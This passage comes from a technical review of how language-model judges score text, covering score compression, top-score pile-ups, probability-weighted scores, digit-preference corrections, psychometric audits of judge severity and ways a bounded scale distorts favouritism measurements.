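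All the models compressed their scores, but some scored more harshly than others. Average bias ranged from 0.49 points too low to 0.28 points too high. Kimi K2.6 had almost no average bias, yet its scores were as compressed as the others'. *MAGIC* (2025), an earlier essay-scoring project, also found that a small Google model's scores stayed near the middle of the scale, while people used all of it.

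Random error cannot explain this pattern. The noisy rater in the clock example has exactly the same spread as the reference, but the typical model's essay scores had only 0.62 times the spread of the human scores, so something else must be narrowing them.

One possible explanation is essay length, which correlated more strongly with human scores (a rank correlation of 0.73) than with the models' scores (0.42). The typical model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points higher than people did and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower. Human scores of 1 are concentrated among short essays and scores of 5 and 6 among long ones, so a model that gives less weight to length will miss many of these scores even if it has no tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. Part of the apparent compression is then a disagreement between people and models about what makes an essay good.

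Some compression would also be sensible for a judge this uncertain. If a rater wants to keep the average squared error small, the spread of its scores should be

best spread = r × spread of the reference scores

where r is the correlation between the rater's impressions and the reference. This is the same reasoning as in Douven's account of cautious human raters. The typical essay judge had a rank correlation of 0.53 with people, so its ideal spread would be roughly 0.53 times theirs, a little less than the 0.62 observed. The models need not be calculating anything of the kind. But by this standard, their main fault is weak agreement with people, and spreading their scores out without improving it would increase the squared error.

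Rangel and Davalos also tested four Anthropic models on 50 of the essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a weighted kappa of 0.748, about the same as the 0.745 between human raters. The best open model reached only 0.604 on the full set, but that is still within Claude Fable 5.1's confidence interval of 0.588 to 0.853. In a random sample of 50 essays, only about three or four would have a human score of 5 or 6, so this test provides little evidence of how the newest models use the top scores.

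### Ratings of short videos

Two judges can also have quite different biases on the same items. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed 673 people short Instagram videos and asked them 17 questions, answered on 1–7 scales, about how exciting, dramatic and novel the videos were. The researchers averaged the answers into one rating per video. They then gave Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni the same videos and a profile of each participant, and had the models predict that person's answers.

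Qwen's ratings varied less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.82 compared with 1.43. Averaging 17 answers does not explain the difference, because Qwen's answers to the 17 questions were about as closely correlated as people's were. Gemini's main fault was that it rated lower than people did, with a mean of 2.66 compared with 3.51. A simple preference for low numbers does not explain this, because its ratings stayed low when the researchers reversed the two ends of each question. With such a preference, the reversal should have turned its low ratings into high ones.

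Gemini's ratings nevertheless correlated more strongly with human ratings (0.38) than Qwen's did (0.24). At Qwen's correlation, squared error would be lowest if its ratings had a standard deviation of 0.24 times the human value of 1.43, or about 0.34. Qwen's ratings varied less than the human ratings but more than this optimum. Whether its compression counts as a bias depends on whether the aim is to reproduce the variety of human answers or to predict each one.

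The researchers also tried adding three examples of other people's ratings and asking for written reasoning before the ratings. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which was 0.29 between people with similar profiles.

| Prompt | Gemini: agreement | Qwen: agreement | Gemini: mean absolute error | Qwen: mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
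| Three examples | 0.23 | 0.19 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Written reasoning | 0.07 | 0.14 | 1.41 | 1.31 |

Examples and written reasoning both reduced the compression. But reasoning also lowered both models' ratings, making them less accurate even though their spread widened. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that step-by-step analysis is poorly suited to quick emotional reactions. Compression and severity responded differently to the same prompt change, which is a good reason to measure them separately.

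### When scores pile up at the top

Other researchers find that judges give too many high scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate chatbot answers to 5,000 prompts, one at a time and without a reference answer. Each prompt had a preferred and a rejected answer. On a 1–10 scale, preferred answers often averaged above 8, and some judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

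The high scores produced many ties. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 3 70B scored GPT-4's preferred answer higher in 50% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in another 42%. On the 1–10 scale, ties fell to 27%. Girrbach and colleagues say the scores are high because most answers look good when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

A judge can average 8 out of 10 without overusing the top score. If it gave 8s and 9s to answers that deserved a 10, it would be avoiding the top score, but it would still look generous whenever most of the answers were mediocre. The study has preferences but no reference scores on the same scale, so it cannot show whether the judge overused the top score or avoided it.

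GPT-5-mini is a clearer example of a judge that uses the top score freely. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with unusual number ranges, it scored its own answers from 0 to 5 and gave 78.9% of them a 5. Many of those answers were probably correct, so this does not prove that the scores were inflated, but it is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to avoid the maximum.

How often the model gave the top score also depended on the prompt. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini's most frequent score was 7.0. For coding problems on that scale, it gave the maximum to 11% of answers when the prompt listed the permitted scores, and to 66% when the prompt told it to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer. The language of the instructions also mattered. On a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, it gave the maximum to 34% of English answers when the prompt was in English, 22% when it was in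 Korean, 14% when it was in Chinese and 39% when it was in Japanese. A fixed reluctance to give extreme scores would not produce such differences.

How often scores fall near the ends of the scale also depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models scored the same attempted solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Scores from two Qwen3 judges, especially the larger one, clustered near 10, while scores from two GPT-OSS judges were spread over much of the scale. Because the judges scored the same solutions, the quality of the solutions cannot explain the difference.

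Judges may also rate model-written text more generously. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a judge gave model-written lesson activities nearly the maximum on several criteria and was less discerning than expert teachers. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) used the same rubric for feedback from a language model and from teaching assistants. The judge rated the model's feedback higher than human raters did, and the teaching assistants' feedback lower.

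Models can even inflate scores by avoiding an endpoint, the lowest one. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small models rate how relevant passages were to a search query, from 0 to 3. Depending on the model and the collection, 45% to 67% of the ratings were above the human label and 5% to 12% were below it. The models usually gave irrelevant passages a 1 or a 2 instead of a 0, and seldom a 3. The inward-error argument applies here too, because a passage that deserves a 0 can only be overrated, so a collection with many such passages will make any noisy judge look lenient.

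Compression is clearest when judges rate human work that covers the whole range of quality, such as the clocks and the student essays. Pile-ups are most common when judges rate fluent answers written by models, often without a reference answer. The items alone may explain some of this contrast. A judge that gives nearly everything a 4 out of 5 will look lenient on mediocre answers and will seem to avoid the top score on excellent ones. But the items alone cannot explain GPT-5-mini's many 5s or the disagreement between the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS judges, so the model and the prompt must matter too. To separate these causes, the same judges would need to use the same prompt to rate human-written and model-written texts with the same wide range of reference scores.

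## Measurements of the probabilities behind a score

The probabilities a model assigns to each possible score show whether a 4 was almost a 5, which the printed score does not. Researchers can also use them to see whether the model favors certain digits regardless of the text it rates.

### From the most likely score to the mean

An early method used these probabilities to make ratings finer. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate summaries and chatbot replies, and noticed two problems with the printed scores. One digit often dominated, such as 3 on a 1–5 scale. The models also mostly gave whole numbers, even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied. Liu and colleagues therefore took the probability-weighted mean, where p(s) is the probability of score s:

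score = Σ p(s) × s

In their illustration, a summary's coherence score is 2.59. The earlier summary, with probabilities of 0.60 for "4" and 0.40 for "3", has a weighted score of 0.60 × 4 + 0.40 × 3 = 3.6. A rewording that moves 0.20 of the probability from "4" to "3" lowers the weighted score by 0.2 whether or not the printed score changes, so the weighted score is a better measure of how much a wording affects the judge.

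Liu and colleagues could not get GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so they sampled 20 scores per text and averaged them. Weighting scores by their probabilities raised the rank correlation with human scores on SummEval from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4.

Weighted scores are a poor way to count endpoint ratings, because a text gets exactly 5 only if all the probability is on "5". Averaging the probability of each endpoint over all the texts avoids this problem. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends weighted scores because texts with different probabilities can have the same most likely score, but they can also have the same weighted score. A text with 0.5 on "1" and 0.5 on "5" has a weighted score of 3, and so does a text with all its probability on "3".

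### Why the mean does better

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a judge's score distribution with its most likely score, using pairs of chatbot answers for which people had marked the better one. The four judges were GPT-4o and three small open models. Each judge scored the answers separately, scored them together, or chose the better one, with and without written reasoning. The mean was more accurate in 92 of the 120 combinations of judge, method and test set.

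The table below shows results on RewardBench, one of the two test collections, for answers scored separately from 1 to 9. A tie counts as half right, and the last column gives the average standard deviation of the score probabilities, converted to points on the scale.

| Judge | Written reasoning | Accuracy of most likely score | Accuracy of mean | Spread in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
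| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% | 0.81 |

The mean is more accurate than the most likely score almost entirely because it breaks ties. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the better answer had the higher mean in 72% of those. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking these ties accounts for about 3.7 points of the observed 4.0-point gain. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. When the most likely scores differ, the two methods are about equally accurate.

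A finer scale did not reduce ties between printed scores. With 99 possible scores instead of nine, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of the pairs. This fits the earlier finding that models use only a few of the numbers on long scales.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer small judges, including Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, on five scales from 1–3 to 1–100. The probability-weighted mean score usually agreed better with people than the most likely score did. But each scale was best for at least one of 30 combinations of judge and dataset, so the choice of scale still mattered with weighting.

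### What written reasoning does to the spread

Written reasoning cut the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities from 0.82 points to 0.31. Wang and colleagues call this a sharpening effect and conclude that it often harms judging, because committing to one line of reasoning removes the model's initial uncertainty.

Wang and colleagues read the probabilities after only one reasoning text for each judgement, so the narrower spread does not show that the judge would repeat its score. They did not test averages over many reasoning texts, so their results are stronger evidence against reading the digit probabilities after a single text than against reasoning in general.

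The loss of accuracy from reasoning also depended on the judge. Removing the reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama's mean by 6.6 points and GPT-4o's by only 0.6, but slightly lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o's most likely score. Reasoning usually helped the small judges when they chose directly between two answers.

### Random numbers as a test of digit preference

If a model prefers certain digits regardless of the text, researchers might be able to measure that preference without any text to rate. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tried to do this by asking judges for random numbers. Their method has five steps:

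1. Write 100 versions of the request "Please generate a random integer between" the lowest and highest scores, and keep the ten with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model.
2. Read the model's probability for each digit of the scale under each request. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, then average them over the ten requests.
3. Compare the result with a uniform distribution. The correction for digit y is B(y) = log(uniform / observed), which is positive for digits that the model picks too rarely and negative for those it picks too often.
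4. When the model rates a text, add λ × B(y) to the logit of each digit and recompute the probabilities. The number λ sets the strength of the correction. Asato and colleagues chose it from values between 0.1 and 1, using a set of texts with human scores.
5. Report the probability-weighted mean of the corrected distribution.

In this example, with invented probabilities, the model returns "5" for half of the random-number requests, and λ is 0.5:

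| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability when rating the text | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Probability as a random number | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| log(0.20 / random-number probability) | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.00 | −0.92 |
| Corrected probability | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The most likely score changes from 5 to 4, and the weighted score falls from 4.00 to 3.62. The probability of a 1 roughly doubles, although nothing in the text suggests it deserves that score.

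Asato and colleagues tested five open models. Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically for judging, were biased toward the highest scores. Gemma 2 9B was biased toward both the lowest and the highest. Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 7B tended to return the digit 1 on scales that start at 0, where 1 is not an endpoint, and had other biases on the 1–5 scale.

A second version of the method put a description of the rating task before the random-number request, which changed the preferences considerably. Asato and colleagues conclude that a preference has to be measured separately for each task. The result also suggests that these models have no fixed preference for particular digits.

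### Other ways to estimate the preference

Contextual calibration estimates a model's preference for certain answers by giving it an input with no content. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed GPT-3 one negative and one positive review, then asked for the sentiment of "N/A". An unbiased model would give "Positive" and "Negative" a probability of 0.5 each, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 0.618. The correction divides each answer's probability by its probability for the content-free input, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A review with a probability of 0.58 for "Positive" would drop to 0.46 and be relabeled "Negative", because 0.58/0.618 is smaller than 0.42/0.382.

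Mathematically, this is the random-number correction with λ = 1. Adding log(uniform / observed) to a logit multiplies the digit's probability by uniform / observed, and the uniform factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The two methods differ only in which prompt supplies the observed probabilities and whether the correction's strength can be adjusted.

Contextual calibration can create endpoint bias in a judge that had none, because the empty input it relies on, such as "N/A", may deserve a definite score. *LAMPO* (2024) points out that a model is right to lean toward "neutral" or "non-offensive" when it sees "N/A". As a summary, "N/A" probably deserves a 1 for coherence, so the correction would make 1s rarer for every summary. For tasks that compare two texts, *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that a model given "N/A" for both tends to answer that one follows from the other,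 because they match. On a similarity scale, such a pair deserves the top score, so the correction would make top scores rarer for real pairs.

Distribution calibration uses the scores people give instead of assuming that all scores should be equally common. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, sampled several scores for each text and averaged them with these weights:

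weight of score y ∝ q(y) / p(y)

Here q(y) is the share of human ratings that equal y, and p(y) is the share of the model's ratings that do. If a model gave an 8 half the time and people gave one a fifth of the time, each 8 would get a weight of 0.4. The method needs human scores for the same texts or similar ones, and it assumes that the new texts have the same mix of quality as the texts people scored.

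Sato and colleagues tested it with four models, on English-to-German translations and on corrected English sentences. It raised the correlation with human scores in four of the eight cases and lowered it in the other four. The largest drop was from 0.180 to 0.021, for Llama 3 8B on the corrected sentences. In most cases the scores became less concentrated on a few numbers, but a more natural-looking distribution did not always come with better ratings.

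### How the corrections compare

Asato and colleagues compared all three methods on four tasks. These are the average rank correlations with human scores over their five judges, multiplied by 100:

| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Distribution calibration | Random numbers | Random numbers with task description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness of responses | 13.0 | 15.6 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
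| Coherence of summaries | 34.4 | 36.8 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Similarity of sentences | 61.9 | 68.1 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| Relatedness of sentences | 56.3 | 62.8 | 55.8 | 58.1 | 61.7 |

The random-number method with a task description did best on summaries and sentence similarity, and contextual calibration did best on helpfulness and relatedness. Distribution calibration was slightly worse on average than no correction, but it had the highest correlation for some judges, such as Llama and Prometheus on helpfulness.

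About four-fifths of the improvement on sentence similarity comes from Llama, whose correlation rose from 7.45 to 47.0. The average for the other four judges rose only from 75.5 to 77.6. Llama's uncorrected ratings were also worse than answering 2.5 every time could be, with a mean squared error of 9.12 on a 0–5 scale, compared with at most 6.25 for the constant answer. The correction may therefore have repaired a failure specific to that model and prompt, which would be weak evidence that it helps a judge that works normally.

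On summaries, the scores themselves also came closer to human scores. The average squared error fell from 2.15 to 1.02 with the random-number method and a task description, and to 1.40 with contextual calibration. Contextual calibration had a smaller error than the random-number method on both sentence tasks.

The random-number method also had an advantage in this comparison, because Asato and colleagues tuned λ on texts with human scores, while contextual calibration uses no human scores. The tuning was unreliable. When they allowed λ up to 10, the average correlation on summaries fell from 38.0 to 31.4, because the best λ for the tuning texts was not the best for the test texts.

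### Is it the same preference?

The method assumes that models favour the same digits when rating as when picking random numbers. The helpfulness results contradict this. Human scores on that 0–4 scale were most often 4, but four of the five judges gave most responses a 3. Those models did not favour 3 when picking random numbers, so the correction treated it as underused and made it even more common. Asato and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability, but if the correction had measured the cause of the overuse, it would have made 3 less common.

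*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o returned 7 in 97% of calls asking for a random number from 1 to 10, and 42 in 78% of calls asking for one from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. A simple bias toward the token "42" would not explain why the model then chose 37 so often. The model may instead be choosing a number that looks random, as people do when they say 7, and the requests may be measuring that choice.

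Models avoid multiples of 10 when picking random numbers, as the experiments on number ranges showed, but they favour 80 and 90 as scores, where looking random is no advantage. The random-number correction would therefore make these overused scores even more common on a 0–100 scale. Sato and colleagues found a similar mismatch on a shorter scale. When their four models rated texts from 0 to 9, the instruction-tuned versions' scores clustered around 8, whereas the usual random choice from 1 to 10 is 7.

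The random-number studies also disagree about endpoints. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, whose models include Llama 3.1 8B, found that instruction-tuned models almost never returned the lowest or highest number. For a range of 1 to 5, 3 was the most common answer in 30 of 33 combinations of model and prompt. Asato and colleagues instead report preferences for endpoints.

One possible reason is that the two studies differed in how they handled prompts the model was unlikely to answer with a bare number. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* left out any case in which valid numbers had less than 10% of the total probability. Asato and colleagues rescaled the digit probabilities without such a limit. If a model is about to begin with a word such as "Sure", the little probability left for digits may be unrelated to the number it would eventually choose.

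This disagreement matters because the correction depends on a ratio that becomes very large for rare digits. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, the typical tuned model gave the number 1 a probability of roughly 0.00003 on the 1–5 range. The correction would multiply the probability of a 1 by about 2.4 if λ were 0.1 and by about 6,000 if λ were 1, whether the text being rated was good or bad.

Even a correction measured on one rating prompt may not work on another. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) measured how 12 open models favoured certain answers to yes/no, entailment and multiple-choice questions, then applied corrections measured in one setting to another. A transfer counted as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Only 10% of transfers between prompt formats succeeded, compared with 10% between models and 22% between datasets. The formats differed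 only in whether an instruction and two examples came before the question. These were not rating tasks, but a request for a random number differs from a rating prompt far more than these formats differed from each other.

The improvements on summaries and sentence similarity are still unexplained. They could come from correcting digit preference, but tuning λ also lets the method reshape the score distribution to fit the human ratings. A simple control would shuffle the corrections among the digits, tune λ in the same way and measure how much of the improvement remained. If most of it remained, the random numbers would not explain why the method works.

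### Tuning and the endpoints

The random-number studies show that instruction tuning concentrates a model's probabilities. Before tuning, the models in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* returned each endpoint 30% to 60% as often as the average number in between. After tuning, they almost never returned either endpoint. Jang and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-2, through its training stages and measured how far its answers were from the distribution they had asked for, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance had already risen from 0.24 to 0.32 after training on example answers, before preference training raised it to 0.41 and a final stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 0.44.

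Sato and colleagues provide the closest evidence on ratings. The untuned versions of their models spread their scores widely, while the tuned versions' scores clustered around 8, just below the maximum. Testing whether training causes endpoint avoidance requires this kind of before-and-after comparison, and the clustering fits that idea. But they did not separate preference training from other tuning, or check whether texts that deserved a 9 were getting an 8. The untuned models may also have spread their scores because they followed the instructions badly. Despite the clustering, the tuned models' scores usually agreed better with people's.

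### When the probabilities are out of reach

All five judges in the study by Asato and colleagues had between 7 and 14 billion parameters and gave their scores without written reasoning. It is unknown whether the corrections would help larger judges, many of which do not expose the probabilities the corrections require.

Some commercial interfaces return no probabilities, and others return them only for the most likely tokens. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) reports that Google's interface gave only the top 20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the same limit in another commercial interface. The first study used a probability of 0.00001 for any score missing from the list. This assumed value hardly affects a weighted mean, because a missing score usually has very little probability. It matters much more for a correction based on logarithms, where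 using 0.000000001 instead lowers the logit by 9.2.

Reasoning models add another difficulty because their first token is not a score. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, the small model Qwen3-0.6B gave a probability of 0.9997 to the marker that opens its reasoning, and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ to all the valid numbers together. Researchers can read the probabilities later, where the model writes its score, but the reasoning may contain other digits, as in "Step 2". The vision-judge researchers therefore searched for the word "Score" and took the first suitable digit after it.

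Sampling complete answers, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4 in 2023, works with any model and also captures the variation between reasoning texts. It is less useful for rare scores. If a judge has a 2% chance of giving a text a 5, there is a 67% chance that 20 runs will include no 5s.

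## Statistical audits of judges as raters

Researchers in psychometrics, the study of tests and ratings, use statistical models to estimate how much of a score comes from the item, how much from the rater and how much from chance. They now apply the same methods to language models that act as judges.

### Splitting a score into its parts

The many-facet Rasch model describes the choice between two neighbouring scores. For item n, judge j and criterion d:

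log( P(score k) / P(score k − 1) ) = θₙ − αⱼ − δ_d − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the item, α the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of the criterion, and τₖ the threshold between scores k − 1 and k. All four are measured in logits. There is no noise term because the model predicts probabilities, not exact scores. Each extra logit of severity divides the odds of the higher of two adjacent scores by about 2.7. For the summary with probabilities of 0.60 for "4" and 0.40 for "3", the odds of a 4 over a 3 are 1.5. With a judge one logit more severe, the odds would fall to 0.55, and the probability of a "4" to 0.36.

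*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits this model separately to people's and language models' ratings of summaries. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies it to hate speech, where the word "severity" can mislead because a severe rater gives lower hatefulness scores and is therefore more tolerant of the comments.

The standard model gives every judge the same thresholds. A judge that avoids 1s and 5s but is fair on average will therefore have a severity near zero, and its avoidance of the endpoints will appear only as a poor fit to the model. To detect this pattern, researchers have to estimate separate thresholds for each judge or look at the share of its ratings that fall at the endpoints.

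The statistical model can also include changes in the test conditions. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a related model for choices between two answers. For each changed condition, it estimates one shift shared by all judges and another specific to each judge. If a new prompt shifted all judges equally, one correction would be enough, but otherwise each judge would need its own.

Generalizability theory asks how much a score would change under other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. It divides the variance of the scores among its sources. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains what each part means for language model ratings. Variance between responses is the signal, and variance between prompts reflects differences in severity. An interaction between responses and prompts means that the order of the responses changes with the prompt. Only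 this reordering affects a ranking, but severity also affects which responses reach a pass mark.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten yes/no elements. A common reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so it barely reflected the judge's mistakes. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A high coefficient may therefore only mean that the answers were easy to tell apart.

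The size of each part varies between studies. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, differences between responses accounted for 67% of the variance in judges' votes. The rest was split about evenly between differences among judges and variation when the same judge voted again. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found that the choice of prompt contributed little variance compared with other sources. It tested only three families of prompts, all common strategies, so the result does not cover prompts designed to be strict or lenient.

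### Twelve judges and 977 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most detailed audit of this kind. Twelve judges from four companies scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, each at least three times. The exam has five criteria worth up to 200 points each, so total scores range from 0 to 1000. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays. The study took 110,571 calls to the models and cost about $460.

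On average, Llama 3.3 70B rated the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 189 points below it. The 219-point difference is equivalent to more than one 40-point step on each criterion. Every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so a researcher who chose a judge by correlation would not see this difference. The human scores came from practice websites that do not identify their raters, so each judge's distance from an accurate score is uncertain, but this does not affect the difference between the judges.

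The variance in total scores divides as follows:

| Source | Share of variance |
| --- | --- |
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Severity of judges | 16.7% |
| Judges ordering the essays differently | 14.3% |
| Repeated runs | 7.8% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Judges' severity varying by topic | 1.0% |

A span depends on the two most extreme judges and tends to grow with the size of the panel. The English essays allow a fairer comparison between the judges and human raters, because two trained people had marked each essay. The standard deviation of the judges' severities was 8 to 15 times the value implied by the gap between the two people. Part of this difference may come from training, since the judges had only a written guide.

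Paraphrasing the rubric also changed the order of the judges by severity, considerably in English (a Kendall's tau of 0.56) but only slightly in Portuguese (0.89).

Averaging the scores of a panel of judges removes the differences in severity between them but leaves the severity they share. Eleven of the twelve judges scored below the human reference, and the average of all twelve is 88 points too low. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern with four judges and 35 criteria rated on ordinal scales. All four judges scored too low on 25 of the criteria and too high on two.

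### What the audit predicted

Sunkavalli preregistered the study, which means writing down the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data. The plan changed once, after a 30-essay pilot but before any analysis of the main data. The record of when the plan was frozen comes from Sunkavalli's own files, with no independent timestamp. These were the confirmatory hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Result |
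| --- | --- |
| Judges differ substantially in severity | Supported |
| Correcting for severity changes which judges agree best with people | Not supported |
| Judges show more halo than trained people | Passed narrowly, then reversed in a later check |
| A judge's scores are consistent across repeated runs | Supported at the temperature used |
| Judges are as accurate as a second trained person | Not supported |
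| New versions change severity but not agreement with people | Refuted |

Correcting for severity reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was 0.029 in weighted kappa, well below the 0.107 that random corrections could produce. The test could only have detected reversals of about 0.11 or more, so smaller ones remain possible. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of demographic bias, reports a more informative null result. It set a margin of 0.067 positions in advance for a penalty in rankings of job applicants, and its data ruled out any penalty above 0.052.

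Halo is the influence of a general impression on the scores for separate criteria. The preregistered test compared judges on the Portuguese essays with people on the English ones. When Sunkavalli later compared judges and people on the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the person with the higher halo of the two. It is therefore still unclear whether judges show more halo than people do. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo in a test of six judges.

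Nine judges reached the preregistered level of consistency with a single run, and the other three needed two. Yet even the best judge was less accurate than a second trained person on three of the four English essay sets. These results are compatible because averaging more runs makes a severe judge's scores more stable without making them less severe.

Severity also varied with the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. The judges' scores were therefore compressed into a narrower range, though errors in the human scores exaggerate this effect. To avoid that problem, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other person's. Compression remained in two of the four sets, was absent in one and reversed in the last.

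A single correction therefore helps only partly. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's average offset from 100 human-scored essays, and correcting for it reduced the typical error on new essays from 191 to 160 points. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterward it wrongly failed 10% but wrongly passed 16%.

### New versions of the same judge

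Replacing a model with its successor changed severity in all five cases that Sunkavalli tested:

| Change | Shift in mean score (0 to 1000) |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its scores would fall by 0.74 of the human standard deviation with no change in the pupils' writing. Scores shift in both directions between models, even within the Sonnet family, so nobody could have predicted the next shift from the previous one.

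Weighted kappa changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected these shifts to be "silent", meaning that kappa would stay the same. The result for Llama was inconclusive. Checking severity directly is still the better way to detect a shift, because it also shows the shift's direction and size. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift takes about 100 essays.

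All of these models ran on Amazon's servers, so the figures reflect changes in the serving software as well as in the models. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. One model showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later under the same name. The models were making investment decisions, not rating text, but a judge that runs on a company's servers could change in the same way.

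### How the end of a scale can look like favouritism

Researchers often use a difference-in-differences design to test whether a judge favours models from its own company. They measure how much higher the judge scores those models than other judges do, then subtract the same figure for unrelated models. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, uses this design to cancel differences in quality between the models. It found that GPT-5.1 favoured its company's models by 0.169 points in English and 0.263 in Chinese, excluding its own answers.

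The subtraction works if a lenient judge adds the same amount to every score, which a bounded scale does not allow. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to every score on a 1–5 scale. A response from its own company that other judges score at 4.0 rises to 4.5, but a rival's response that they score at 4.8 can rise only to 5.0. The gains are 0.5 and 0.2, so the judge appears to favour its own company by 0.3 points although it is equally lenient to both.

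The same limit can hide real favouritism. Suppose a judge would add 1.0 to its own company's responses, which start at 4.8, and 0.5 to a rival's, which start at 4.0. On a scale that ends at 5, the recorded gains are 0.2 and 0.5, so the judge appears biased against its own company.

A scale's upper limit can distort comparisons even between systems with equal average scores. Suppose that, on a scale ending at 5, one system gets a 4 for every response and another gets 3s and 5s equally often, so both average 4.0. Adding 0.5 to every score below 5 raises the first average by 0.5 but the second by only 0.25, because the 5s cannot increase.

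*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) used a similar comparison for peer review. Reviews written with a language model's help gave higher ratings than human reviews of the same paper, by 0.340 points for papers also written with a model's help and 0.244 points for other papers. The difference between these two increases was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). Even without favouritism, the increase could be smaller for the other papers if human reviewers had already rated them closer to the top of the scale.

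Endpoint avoidance can also distort comparisons with a control group. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments to them, by comparing risky conversations with control conversations. One judge gave the controls an average of 0.289, while a second judge, which rarely gave a 0, averaged 1.207. With the second judge's higher baseline, 12 of the 24 planned comparisons were significant, compared with 22 under the first judge, and the effects for both Claude models turned negative. The two judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

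### Models for bounded scores

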